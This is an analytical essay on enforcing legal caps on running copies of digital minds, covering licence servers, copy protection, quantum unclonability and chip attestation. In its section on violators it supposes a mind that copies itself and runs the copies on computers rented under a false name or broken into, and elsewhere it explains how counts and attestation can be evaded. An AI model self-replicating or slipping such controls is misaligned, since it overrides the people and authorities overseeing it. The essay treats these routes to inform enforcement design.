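# Enforcing Caps on Running Instances of Digital Minds

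## What a cap on running copies would have to control

A digital mind is a mind that exists as software. It may be an emulation, which models one person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would, or an artificial system with no human original. Either kind may have interests of its own, and anyone with its data and enough computers can run many copies of it. A cap on running instances is a legal limit on how many of these minds may run at the same time. A legislature could set the cap for one mind and its copies, for one owner of computers, or for a whole society. No country has passed such a law, and it is an open question whether any country could enforce one.

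Digital minds are still largely hypothetical. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a study for the research group Rethink Priorities, counts a system as a digital mind if it shows enough of certain observable traits, such as consistent goals, a stable personality and the ability to learn. It leaves aside whether machines can be conscious. On that loose definition, Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the margin of error covers several orders of magnitude. Shiller also expects demand, rather than a shortage of computing power, to set the number. If that is right, a society that wants fewer minds than the market will supply has to limit them by law, because a lack of hardware will not do so.

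### Files and running minds

A mind file is the stored data from which a digital mind can start. For an emulation, it records the neurons, how they connect and how strongly. For an artificial system, it holds the numbers that training produced and whatever the system has learned since. The file does nothing until software called a runtime executes it on a computer, whose owner or operator is called the host. Each execution in progress is a running instance, and a cap counts these instances.

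Storing a mind is different from running it. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), by the economist Robin Hanson, "uploads" (emulated people) save backups of themselves, and after a fatal accident the latest backup goes into a new brain and body. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that it will be easy to "resurrect" a digital person from a saved copy, and therefore considers a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. A saved mind does not think or suffer until it is reloaded. It also does not draw a stipend, vote or compete for jobs, which are the activities that worry advocates of a cap.

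A limit on stored files would also be nearly impossible to enforce. On the figures worked out below, the data for one human brain might come to 125 terabytes, which fits on five 30-terabyte hard drives that can be carried in a rucksack and stored without electricity. The limit would also do harm by outlawing backups. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that society should preserve the states of early AI systems so that it can compensate them later for the restrictions that safety required. There is therefore good reason to exempt stored files from a cap, although a large stored population can then become a large running one in the time it takes to load the data.

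A cap needs a rule for counting instances, and a workable one is to count every separate execution of a mind file as one instance, whatever its speed or hardware. Two copies on one computer are two instances, ten minds taking turns on one processor are ten, and one mind spread over a thousand chips is one. One reason for this rule is Bostrom and Shulman's view that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one run, even on the same computer. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) also treats each running instance as a separate subject. Philosophers dispute the point, and *Where is the Mind?* (2026), for example, prefers to identify an AI individual with a model as it runs on a single conversation.

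### Why limit copying at all

The best-known argument for a limit begins with the speed of copying. Human populations take centuries to multiply, while software multiplies as fast as somebody can supply the hardware. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that manufacturers can keep supplying it as long as the new minds earn enough to cover the cost.

Suppose that a state pays everyone a basic income out of taxes, a common proposal for an economy in which AI has put people out of work, and that digital minds have at least as good a claim to it as humans. The money soon runs out. If the state pays everyone the same amount, the payment has to fall below what keeps a human alive, towards the much lower cost of running a digital mind. If the state pays where the money does the most good, nearly all of it goes to digital minds, since a sum that buys a human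 one more day might buy a digital mind a year. Under one person, one vote, the most prolific copiers also end up with an enormous majority, and with it the power to set welfare payments and rewrite property law.

Shulman and Bostrom test their remedy by imagining it applied to humans. If people could pour garden waste into a reactor and have a baby every few minutes, they argue, societies would restrict how fast anyone could reproduce, and few would find that outrageous. The law might require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or it might issue reproductive permits by quota. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make all the duplicates share one vote. They argue that rules that would be fair for humans with these powers should also be fair for digital minds that have them. In the later paper, they add a reason based on the welfare of the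 copies. Firms and states that create minds for profit may lack a parent's sympathy, so the law has to stop these creators from making minds that would not have adequately good lives.

Only the quota is strictly a cap. The argument as a whole shows only that a society cannot have unlimited copying, equal welfare payments and equal votes all at once, and Shulman and Bostrom say that treating humans and digital minds unequally is another way to avoid the conflict. But the bond and the shared vote, like the quota, would need a reliable count of the minds that are running.

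Hanson considered the same population explosion a quarter of a century earlier and drew nearly the opposite lesson. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload. She is willing to make a copy whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, and the copy can borrow the money for its own hardware. If even a few such lawyers exist and nobody stops them, they keep copying until the wage for contract law drops to the least that any one of them will accept. Hanson expected voters to demand a ban on this, and expected the ban to fail. Without a world government or strong treaties, some other country would allow uploads, and the ban would only have delayed them. Even under a world government, people might copy in secret and hide the copies with cryptography. Hanson also thought delay would make the change more sudden and more unequal, because computers would get cheaper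 in the meantime. Hanson recommended taxing uploads and copies instead of forbidding them, and giving the proceeds to the people who lose from the change.

Hanson's essay predicts evasion in only a few sentences and does not work out where a secret copy would get its hardware. Cryptography can hide what a computer is computing, but not the purchase of the chips or the electricity bill. A tax would still require counting copies, since undiscovered copies cannot be taxed, but it would weaken the motive for hiding them. A host who dodges a tax saves only the tax, whereas a host who dodges a quota keeps the whole profit from a forbidden copy, so under a moderate tax many hosts would rather pay than hide. (Hanson warns against especially heavy taxes on uploads because he fears revolt.) The point about other countries is harder to answer, and it counts against a tax almost as much as against a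 cap.

### What every instance needs

An instance, legal or illegal, needs a mind file, a runtime, chips, electric power and a host willing to run it. It cannot run if any of these is missing, so each is a point of control.

An authority can restrict who holds a mind file and who may use a runtime. But both are information, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. The owner may not notice, and no court order can recover every copy. Even nearly complete control over files and software can therefore be of little use after the first leak.

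Chips are made in factories and have to be shipped, and stealing one adds only one chip's capacity. Large amounts of power are even harder to hide than chips, because electricity passes through a meter or a generator and leaves the building as heat. Hardware controls can therefore be useful even if some chips escape them, since losing 5 per cent of the chips allows at most about 5 per cent more minds.

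The host is the only item on the list that a court can fine or imprison, and it also has the most power over the mind. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, from the blog Cold Takes, describes a world in which whoever owns a server may run anything on it, including copies of anyone. Server owners could experiment on the copies, force them to work, or publish the files so that every other server owner could do the same. Holding hosts legally responsible for what they run would help prevent such treatment, whatever number the cap sets.

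### How much hardware one mind takes up

How well an authority can enforce a cap by controlling chips and power depends on the footprint of each running instance, meaning the processing speed, memory and electricity it needs. Searches for hidden computers are more likely to find large sites than small ones, so a mind that fills a warehouse is much easier to police than one that fits in a cupboard.

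Hanson assumed that a brain model running at normal human speed needs 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. A convenient yardstick is the Nvidia H100, an accelerator, which is a chip built for the arithmetic that large AI models need. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put a cluster of 100,000 of them at over 10^20.) By speed, then, one mind needs one chip. By memory the answer is very different. 10^15 bits is 125 terabytes, or 125,000 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes:

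125,000 ÷ 80 ≈ 1,560 chips

An H100 with its supporting equipment draws about one kilowatt, so the whole set could draw up to 1.6 megawatts, roughly the average use of 1,300 American homes. In practice it would draw less, because nearly all of its arithmetic capacity would go unused.

Later estimates of speed are mostly close to Hanson's, while those of memory are higher. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, found 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough. Carlsmith did not estimate memory, but warned that it is a separate constraint and often the tighter one. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses round values of 10^16 operations a second and 10^15 bytes of memory, eight times Hanson's memory figure. It presents these as reference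 units and does not claim that such a computer would reproduce a mind.

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, as many as a human brain has, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The simulation needed at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes, with about 2,650 terabytes of memory in total, just to fit in memory. On 18,432 nodes it sustained 24 quadrillion operations a second, about 1 per cent of those nodes' peak speed.

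| Estimate | Operations per second | H100s by speed | Memory (terabytes) | H100s by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | 10^15 | 1 | 125 | 1,560 |
| Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17 | 0.01 to 100 | no estimate | – |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^16 | 10 | 1,000 | 12,500 |
| Feng and colleagues | 2.4 × 10^16 (achieved) | 24 | up to 2,650 | up to 33,000 |

None of these figures measures what a mind needs. Zanichelli and colleagues call the requirement radically uncertain, because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation must include; a 2008 roadmap for the field gave a range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second. The simulation in Shenzhen does not reproduce any particular person, and it cannot learn because its synapses never change. Because the wiring is drawn at random and stays fixed, the program can regenerate a synapse from its random seed whenever it needs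 one. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about 22 per cent of the original. A real person's memories presumably lie in connections that cannot be regenerated from a seed, so an emulation of that person would have to store them.

Processing power has also been growing faster than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues compare a leading supercomputer of 2004 with one of 2024 and find that processing power grew about 42,400-fold, while memory grew about 540-fold. They identify memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains.

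Slowing a digital mind down reduces the processing it needs but not the amount of memory. Cold Takes pictures digital people retiring to a pleasant life at very low speed because it is cheap. At a hundredth of normal speed, Hanson's upload needs only a hundredth of an H100's arithmetic, but it still needs all 125 terabytes, since every connection in the brain has to be stored. That memory can be slower, though. Most of LineShine's memory is ordinary server memory, 512 gigabytes to a node, and about 245 nodes' worth of it would hold the upload without any accelerators. An authority that counted only accelerators would miss a population of slow minds run this way.

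A cap on instances does not limit the amount of thinking, because a host who has reached the cap can get more work out of the permitted instances by running them faster. The 1,560 chips that hold one mind can do 1,560 times the arithmetic it needs at normal speed. Moving data between the chips would use up much of that surplus, but whatever remained would let the host speed up the mind at little extra cost. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware.

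With today's hardware, a cap on brain emulations would hardly restrict anyone, because a million of Hanson's uploads would take 1.56 billion H100s and, at full draw, more electricity than all US power stations can supply. Better hardware could change that. Hanson calculated that a brain built from nanomechanical parts, which nobody can yet make, could run about 260 times faster than a human one on 16 watts. Artificial minds also need not be nearly as large as a brain, and many of today's large language models already fit on a single server with eight accelerators. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster might hold conversations for a hundred different virtual friends. All hundred use the same stored weights, so the hundredth adds far less to memory use than the first. If each friend counts as an instance, a host can add instances with almost no change in hardware. A count of chips therefore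 gives a fair ceiling on the number of emulations but a very loose one on the number of artificial minds.

### Who would break the cap

The most likely offender is a licensed host running more copies than it reports. Its mind files and runtime are lawful, its chips are registered, and its electricity contract is ordinary. Only the number of copies on its return is false. Hanson describes the motive, which is that each further copy of a good worker earns money. An extra emulation would need another thousand or more chips, which an inspector might notice, but an extra artificial mind on shared weights might show up only in the software's own records, which the host keeps.

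A thief has none of these advantages and has to steal or buy the mind file, then find somewhere to run it. Hanson feared that pirates could make millions more copies from a single stolen one, hide them and torture them into working. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating such software can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. At present hardware requirements, the thief's difficulty is getting enough hardware, and running millions of copies of anything as large as a brain is out of reach. Hanson also expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid about security and to prefer bodies with skulls that self-destruct when someone breaks in, so an authority hunting for stolen copies could probably count on the originals' help.

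Most of the points of control disappear when the host is a state. A government issues its own licences, can build data centres and power stations, and can turn inspectors away at the border. It could exceed the cap openly, as a haven for hosts from elsewhere, or secretly while claiming to comply. It also has a motive that private hosts lack. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a society with a fast-growing digital population and access to unclaimed resources could dwarf its rivals and leave them powerless in a conflict. Fines and prison sentences don't work against a government, so the remaining tools are treaties, trade and control over the supply of chips.

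The fourth violator is a mind that copies itself. *How to Count AIs* (2026) observes that making copies is easy for AI agents as well as for the laboratories that build them. A mind that can read out its own state doesn't need to steal a mind file, but to run the copy it must rent computers under a false name, break into someone else's, or pay a willing owner. Punishment may not deter it. Bostrom and Shulman note that legal sanctions assume an individual who fears them, and that a group of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal would not. They suggest aiming the sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created it. Hanson similarly suggested holding every copy of an upload responsible for what any one of them does, through fines where possible, and letting the family of copies insure itself against its own members. That gives law-abiding copies a reason to watch the others,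 but it only works if the family has assets to lose.

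## Licensing the mind file and the software that runs it

The cheapest way to enforce a cap would be to write it into the software. A runtime would need a license from an authority before it started a mind, and the authority would issue only as many licenses as the cap allows. Software firms have sold programs on these terms since the 1980s. The method works well on customers who intend to comply, but it has mostly just delayed people who want extra copies.

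### A server that counts permits

Under a floating licence, a company buys a fixed number of permits, say ten, and computers on its network may run up to ten copies of the program at once. This is a small-scale cap on running instances. Revenera's *Floating (Concurrent) Licenses*, a manual page from a maker of licensing software, shows a sample licence file. The file names the server that counts the copies in use and grants two permits for one product, six for another and one for a third. Each line carries an expiry date and the vendor's digital signature, which becomes invalid if a customer changes the 2 to a 20.

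Flexera's *Background Information about Concurrent Licensing* describes what happens when someone uses such a program. When the user launches it, its licensing code requests a permit from the server. If one is free, the server marks it as taken and sends back a message that lets the program open. When the user quits, the program sends another message and the server returns the permit to the pool. If all ten permits are in use, the eleventh user has to wait.

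A program that crashes never sends the closing message, so many systems also require renewal. Profound Logic's *Seat Heartbeat Signal* describes a scheme in which each running copy sends the server a signal at a set interval, typically every 24 hours. If the signals stop, the server frees the permit for someone else, and if the copy is still running, its licensed features switch off. The permit is then a lease, which expires unless the holder renews it. The copy has to stop before the server reassigns its permit, or two copies will run on one permit. The copy relies on the host's clock to determine when to stop.

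Vendors tend to settle awkward cases in the customer's favour. Flexera explains that if the server fails, all users lose their licences, but their programs do not suddenly stop. A user who needs to leave the network can borrow a licence for a fixed number of days. But faults can also hurt the customer. Revenera's *additional license consumed on client reconnection post heartbeat interval* describes one in which a program loses its connection, reconnects and takes out a second licence, while the first stays checked out for ever. That is a nuisance in an engineering office, but in a registry of minds it would stop somebody from starting a lawful person. A runtime for minds would also need a rule for missed renewals, and it should surely pause the mind and save its state, since a network failure should not kill anyone.

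The server also has to require a separate permit for each running instance of a mind. Intel's *How does floating license checkout work?* describes a different rule for compilers, the programs that turn source code into working software. The server identifies a user by user name and machine name, so one person on one machine can generally use several features of the product on a single permit. If the same person spreads a job over a cluster of computers, each machine takes up a permit. Under this rule, a hundred minds on one server could count as one, and one emulation spread over a thousand machines would count as a thousand.

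All this assumes that nobody has tampered with the program or the licence server. A host who owns the computer can try to alter the program so that it no longer requests a licence, and a host who also runs the licence server can try to alter that too. SoftwareKey's *Concurrent / Network Floating Licensing* warns customers that a completely disconnected site has no obvious authority on hand that can enforce the limit securely. For sites with a connection, it recommends keeping the count on SoftwareKey's own server. A public authority would presumably want to keep the count on a server of its own.

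### Dongles, activation and revoked keys

Another method ties the program to a machine. The program can require a dongle, a small device that plugs into the computer, or check for something already inside the machine, such as the identifying number of its network card. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, gives two conditions for this to work. The host must not be able to fake the machine's identity or edit out the check. They thought this easier than protecting a song or a film, which also requires hiding a secret key, but they noted that people had broken every software copy-protection system sold by then.

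A dongle limits how many machines can run the software, but not how many copies run on each machine. An authority could tighten the limit by issuing one dongle per permitted instance and making the runtime check for it constantly, so that two instances could not share one. That might be practical for a few thousand emulations that each fill a room, but not for a hundred virtual friends on one server.

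Online activation replaces the device with an exchange of messages. The program sends its serial number and a description of the machine to the vendor's server. If the serial number has activations left, the server returns a signed approval that works only on that machine. Many programs activate once and then run for years without contacting the server again, so the vendor knows how many machines it has approved but not how many copies are running.

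When a key leaks, the vendor can revoke it by adding it to a list of keys that servers and players no longer accept. When the key for one model of Blu-ray player is revoked, for example, new discs will not open with it, but discs already in the shops still will. Revocation would have the same limit for mind files. It could protect files that the authority encrypts afterward, but a file that somebody has already decrypted needs no key.

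Biddle and colleagues conclude from satellite television that an operator's losses from a leaked key grow with the number of customers who share it. A satellite operator broadcasts one signal to millions of homes, so all of them need the same key. Changing the key every few seconds helps only a little if pirates can pass on the new one fast enough. A mind file doesn't need to be broadcast, so each file could have its own key, and a leaked key would then expose only one mind.

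The runtime performs the licence check, but the mind file is passive data, like a song. A pirate who copies it can use any runtime that can read it. Licensing the runtime therefore achieves little unless the file is also encrypted and only licensed runtimes can obtain the key. To keep the key from altered runtimes, the authority would need chips that report which software they have loaded.

### What copy protection achieved

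Film studios began selling encrypted DVDs in the late 1990s. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal to break such protection or to distribute tools for breaking it, and the European Union adopted similar rules in 2001. By the end of 1999, a program that removed the encryption was on the internet. A US court ordered a hacker magazine to take it down, but Biddle and colleagues recount that the code had already spread to websites, newsgroups and T-shirts. They class the DVD system as weak because what one person learned by defeating one player worked on all the others, a problem they call "break once, break everywhere". In a stronger design, knowledge gained from breaking one machine would not help anyone break another.

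The law worked better against companies. In 2009, a US court barred the software firm RealNetworks from selling a program that copied DVDs to a hard drive. Like RealNetworks, a licensed host would have an address and a reputation. Biddle and colleagues also thought piracy was less of a threat to goods sold to corporations, because corporations mostly try to obey the law and police their own networks.

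Their wider argument assumes that some of the people who receive a widely distributed film, song or program will be able to copy it, that people will copy it if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link them. If so, one person who breaks the protection can supply everyone, and protection can only delay the first free copy. They estimated that existing systems had protected material for months to years, but mostly material that few people were trying to steal. They also thought that protection drives customers away, because a locked song costs money and does less than the free one. Because of dongles, software firms had already lost sales to unprotected rivals and to hacked versions of their own programs. They concluded that sellers have to compete with pirates on price and convenience.

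Three years later, the record company Sony BMG sold millions of music CDs that installed copy-restriction software on the Windows computers that played them. The software hid itself from the computer's owner in a way that could also hide other files, and virus writers soon began to use it. Sony BMG recalled the discs and settled with customers, US states and the Federal Trade Commission. People who had downloaded the same music illegally never received the software. An enforcement program for minds would similarly have deep access to every lawful host's computers, so a flaw in it would first expose the minds that were running lawfully.

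The industry's own figures show how much copying has survived all this. BSA, a trade association of software companies, estimated that 37 per cent of the software on the world's personal computers in 2017 was unlicensed, with about 15 per cent in the United States and more than 80 per cent in some poorer countries. BSA has an interest in a high number, and it derives the figure from surveys and market data because nobody can count illegal copies directly. Taken at face value, it is a rate that software companies can live with and that would wreck a cap. If 37 of every 100 running minds were unlicensed, the real population would exceed the legal one by 59 per cent:

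100 ÷ 63 ≈ 1.59

At the American rate, the excess would be about 18 per cent.

Video games provide the best measurement of what a delay is worth. Many publishers buy Denuvo, a program that makes a game's copy protection hard to tamper with. The economist William Volckmann studied 86 games that used it, all released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and December 2022. According to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024), he found that a game loses about 20 per cent of its total revenue if hackers break the protection in the first week, 5 per cent if they take six weeks, and close to nothing if they take twelve.

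Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* notes that Volckmann had no sales figures and estimated them from user reviews and player counts. News reports disagree about the average loss. Slashdot gives 19 per cent, while Heise's *Copy protection for games does not have to last long* gives a mean of 15 per cent and a median of 20 per cent over the first twelve weeks. Heise adds that expensive or well-reviewed games were not cracked any sooner than others, which makes it more likely that the cracking itself caused the loss. The advice to publishers was that they could remove Denuvo after about three months and lose very little.

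Even three months now looks optimistic. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that hackers released versions of six games without the protection over two days in September 2026. Most of the six were old, but the hacker who did most of this work had needed only a month for one new game, and the protection on another was broken at about the time it went on sale. Denuvo sued that hacker later in the month over 26 games. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that the company did not know the defendant's name and was asking for an order that would also cover future games. The hacker replied on a public forum that everything would continue as normal. However, Banasiak's *Denuvo wygrało?* reports that a well-known pirate group has given up bypassing the system, and InternetUA says that the pirates had until recently depended almost entirely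 on the hacker Denuvo sued. How long a protection system lasts therefore depends heavily on whether a few skilled people take an interest in it, which an authority cannot plan around.

The record supports the view that copy protection delays copying more than it prevents it. It also supports keeping the file away from customers altogether. Users of a web search engine receive only answers, and nobody has ever pirated a search engine from its answers. By contrast, in early 2023 the technology company Meta sent the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Music streaming is the usual example of withholding the file, but it is a poor one because the listener's device receives the whole song and can record it. Streaming has drawn many people away from piracy, probably because of the price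 and convenience that Biddle and colleagues recommended.

Under a cap, a few large hosts should hold the mind files, and everyone else should hire the minds over a network. Most people already use large AI models this way. A thief or a dishonest employee can still take a file from a host, but the authority has a few sites to watch instead of millions of customers' computers.

### Why a file cannot limit its own copies

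A mind file could not count its own running copies, however it was designed. The copies are identical, and if two hosts start them with the same inputs, they do the same thing, so nothing in either copy could reveal that the other exists. A server, a device or an inspector outside the file has to keep the count.

A file might contain a licence check that nobody can find and remove. Hiding the check this well requires obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. Ideally, an attacker who had the scrambled program could learn no more from it than by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) that no method can achieve this ideal for every program.

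The proof uses two programs. Program C contains a secret input α and a secret answer β, and returns β when given α and zero when given anything else. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on α and returns 1 if the result is β. Anyone who has both programs, however thoroughly scrambled, can feed C to D and get a 1. Someone who can only send inputs to C will almost never hit on α, and so cannot distinguish C from a program that always returns zero. The scrambled code therefore reveals information that its answers would not. Barak and colleagues then merge the two programs into one and strengthen the result, so that an attacker can recover the entire source code from any working version.

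They admit that their example is somewhat contrived, and they leave open whether weaker kinds of scrambling could protect useful programs. Cryptographers have since found candidates for one weaker kind, called indistinguishability obfuscation. It guarantees only that if two programs of equal length behave identically, nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. Hiding a licence check may therefore be possible in theory, but scrambling does not stop copying, because a pirate can copy a program without understanding it.

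Quantum physics offers a way round this, since no process can duplicate an unknown quantum state. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2009 to encode a program in such a state, so that its owner could run it as often as they liked but could never turn it into two working copies. The most general results so far are those of Behera, Cakan and Goyal (2026), in *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography*. Their proof turns on a game. A pirate receives a specially prepared state of n quantum bits and divides it in any way between two accomplices, who may not communicate afterwards. Both accomplices then get the same yes-or-no question, which anyone with the whole state could answer with certainty. The probability that both answer correctly is at most

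1/2 + 2^(−Ω(n))

where Ω(n) stands for a quantity that grows at least in proportion to n, so the second term soon becomes negligible. The pirate can reach 1/2 simply by giving one accomplice the whole state and letting the other guess. Splitting the state gains almost nothing beyond that.

Behera and colleagues use this to build copy protection for programs that check a password and for a broad class of cryptographic functions, assuming that secure indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Nobody has shown that a mind belongs to any class of programs that such a scheme can protect. In *Secure Software Leasing*, Ananth and La Placa (2020) proved, under their own cryptographic assumptions, that some programs can never be protected this way, because anyone with a working quantum version can convert it back into an ordinary program. They also point out that protection is meaningless for a program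 that a pirate can learn from its answers. Minds may be partly learnable. A pirate who questions a digital contract lawyer for long enough might be able to train an imitation. It would not be the same person, but it might be good enough to sell, and a cap would have to count it as one more mind.

Ananth and La Placa proposed a more modest goal, secure software leasing. The owner lends out a program as a quantum state, which the borrower can run until the lease ends and must then return. If the returned state passes the owner's test, the borrower should no longer be able to run the program. An authority would want this assurance when a host says it has shut down an instance. But the guarantee covers only copies that run on the approved runtime, and a cap has to stop hosts that use unlicensed ones. In Ananth and La Placa's example, it does not matter if a pirate copies Microsoft Office, so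 long as the copy will not run on Windows. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) objects that this allows a pirate to copy what the program does and guarantees only that the owner can detect the copying.

Later schemes drop that restriction for cryptographic keys. *A Simple Framework for Secure Key Leasing* (2024) notes that these schemes need only standard assumptions, whereas keys that nobody can copy still depended on obfuscation. An authority could in principle lease a host the key to an encrypted mind file. But once the host has used the key, the decrypted file is ordinary data, and returning the key does not delete it.

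Cryptography alone cannot even produce a program that runs only once. *Uncloneable Cryptography* (2022) reports that such programs are impossible in general but become possible if one assumes a memory that can be read only once. The quantum schemes also depend on hardware, since someone has to store the fragile quantum state and run the protected program on a quantum computer without destroying that state. No existing quantum computer comes close to doing this for a program the size of a brain.

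### How a mind differs from a film or a game

A game publisher can be content with delaying piracy by twelve weeks, because most of a game's sales come early. But a digital mind that works as a contract lawyer can do as much work if its file leaks in the thirteenth week as if it leaks in the first. A stolen mind may be worth little once better ones are on sale, but each running copy still counts as one instance under a cap and may suffer as much as a newer mind.

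A leaked mind file also spreads differently from a pirated film, because each running copy can earn the money to buy hardware for the next. One leaked file can therefore grow into a population as large as the available computers can hold, so the average rate of piracy is a poor guide to whether a cap will hold. A system that protected 99.9 per cent of mind files would still fail if one of the others was a productive worker's and there was a great deal of unregistered hardware to run it on.

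In other ways, minds are easier to protect. Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to things sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous customers, and explicitly excluded military and industrial secrets. A mind file that only three companies hold is closer to an industrial secret. Large files also take longer to steal. A mind file of Hanson's 125 terabytes would take nearly twelve days to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and a host would have a fair chance of noticing. A one-terabyte artificial mind would take a little over two hours, which would be easier to miss.

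Pirates also need hardware that can run the file. Biddle and colleagues list widely available playback devices among the requirements for illegal file sharing, and almost any computer can play a film. Few pirates could find the hardware for an emulation, but an artificial mind may fit on one server, so file protection matters most for minds that need little hardware.

If a file leaks, the authority may be able to trace its source. Biddle and colleagues describe fingerprinting, in which the seller hides a different mark in each customer's copy, so that a copy found on the black market identifies the customer who leaked it. They warn that someone who obtains several copies can compare them and blur the marks. A mind file also has a natural fingerprint, because its memories stop when it was saved. An investigator could ask the mind where it was then and who was running it.

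The mind may also care who gets its file. Besides the fear of theft, Hanson suggests a commercial reason. Training a mind for a profession is expensive, so a family of copies may want to keep its price up to recover the cost. It could do this by deciding centrally how many copies there should be, leaving no single copy free to make more. Such a family would already be enforcing a private cap and would have a strong reason to report anyone who made unauthorized copies. Hanson also expects uploads to be wary of travelling as data without strong cryptography.

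Other minds will want to be copied. Some may value having copies of themselves as people value having children, and Hanson expects selection to favour minds that copy themselves whenever it is profitable, since they leave the most copies. The protection is an obstacle to these minds, but a mind that may read its own file to make a backup can also send the file to somebody else. If the authority removes that access, the mind depends on its host for backups, and a mistreated mind cannot escape by sending its file elsewhere.

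A compromise would be to encrypt each file so that opening it takes two keys, one held by the mind or its chosen representative and one by the authority. Starting a copy would then require the mind's consent as well as the authority's, which the authority would withhold above the cap. The scheme is weakest while a mind is running, because the mind has to be decrypted to think, and a host who can read the computer's memory can copy it from there without either key.

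## Proving what a computer runs and counting the instances

The usual way to stop a host from copying a running mind out of memory is to run it in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, even with full control of the operating system. The processor encrypts whatever leaves the enclave for ordinary memory, using a key that stays inside the chip. It can also prove to a remote party which software the enclave has loaded, a process called attestation. An authority could use this proof to release the key that decrypts a mind file only to a runtime that obeys the cap. Attestation does not show how many copies are running, so the authority must count them separately.

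### From a key in the chip to a running mind

Attestation starts in the factory, where the manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. Gloria Z explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) that this key certifies other keys, which sign the chip's reports. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are enclaves and similar protected areas.) Anyone can use the manufacturer's certificates to check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.

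When the host starts the runtime, the chip measures it by computing a hash, a short number that changes if the host alters even one byte of the program. The runtime also generates a new pair of keys, a public one that encrypts messages and a private one that decrypts them.

The runtime then asks the authority for the key to a mind file, and the authority replies with a random number that it will never use again. The chip signs a report containing this number, the measurement and the runtime's public key. The number proves that the report is new. The authority checks the signature and confirms that the chip's internal software is up to date and that the measurement is on its list of approved runtimes. If every check passes, the authority encrypts the mind file's key with the runtime's public key, so that only this enclave can decrypt it. The enclave then decrypts the mind and starts it.

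The IETF, which sets internet standards, describes attestation in *RFC 9334*. In its terms, the enclave is the attester and its report is evidence. A verifier judges the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. Under a cap, one authority could do both jobs, but a cautious legislature might give them to separate bodies.

Companies have begun to protect AI models in this way. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard for AI builders whose customers want to run a model on their own machines. OPAQUE, which released the standard, says it has carried out the whole exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel processors. The public demonstration shows much less, because it uses invented evidence and a placeholder key and skips the cryptographic check on the accelerator. The Agentic AI Foundation's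 *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* reports a trial in which the software released the key to an approved runtime and refused it to an altered one.

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that if an approved program has a function for exporting the model, attestation does not remove it. A runtime for minds must have no such function, and it must request a separate permit for every mind it runs.

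The measurement also has to cover everything that affects how the program behaves. Gloria Z cites the security firm Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, which found that gaps in what was measured were a major source of weaknesses. If the maximum number of minds were set in a separate file that the chip did not measure, the host could raise it from 1 to 100 and still get a valid report.

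### Which chips offer it

Intel's SGX, the enclave that researchers have studied most, protects a single program. *No Forking Way* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2023) notes that Intel has dropped SGX from its newest desktop processors but kept it for servers, where the protected memory can reach a terabyte. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so ordinary software can run inside one with little change. Google, Microsoft and Tencent rent out such machines.

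Most minds would also need accelerators. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists attestation on the Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin generations of its chips. The company says protected models run at up to 98 per cent of normal speed, though this is a seller's best-case figure. In its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized computer, one protected area covers 72 accelerators, 36 processors and the links between them.

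That is plenty for an artificial mind the size of today's models. An emulation with Hanson's 125 terabytes of memory would need more than one rack, and each rack would have to attest to the others before they exchanged parts of the mind. The authority would then have to issue one permit for the whole group. At the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) in June, NVIDIA still called it a challenge to attest dozens of accelerators, processors and switches as a single system.

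### Why identical enclaves escape the count

An SGX enclave has two identities, one that the chip computes from the program and one that names the program's developer. If a host loads the same program into two enclaves on one machine, the enclaves share both identities, and Intel acknowledges that no mechanism can tell them apart. Only the machine's resources limit how many such enclaves the host can start.

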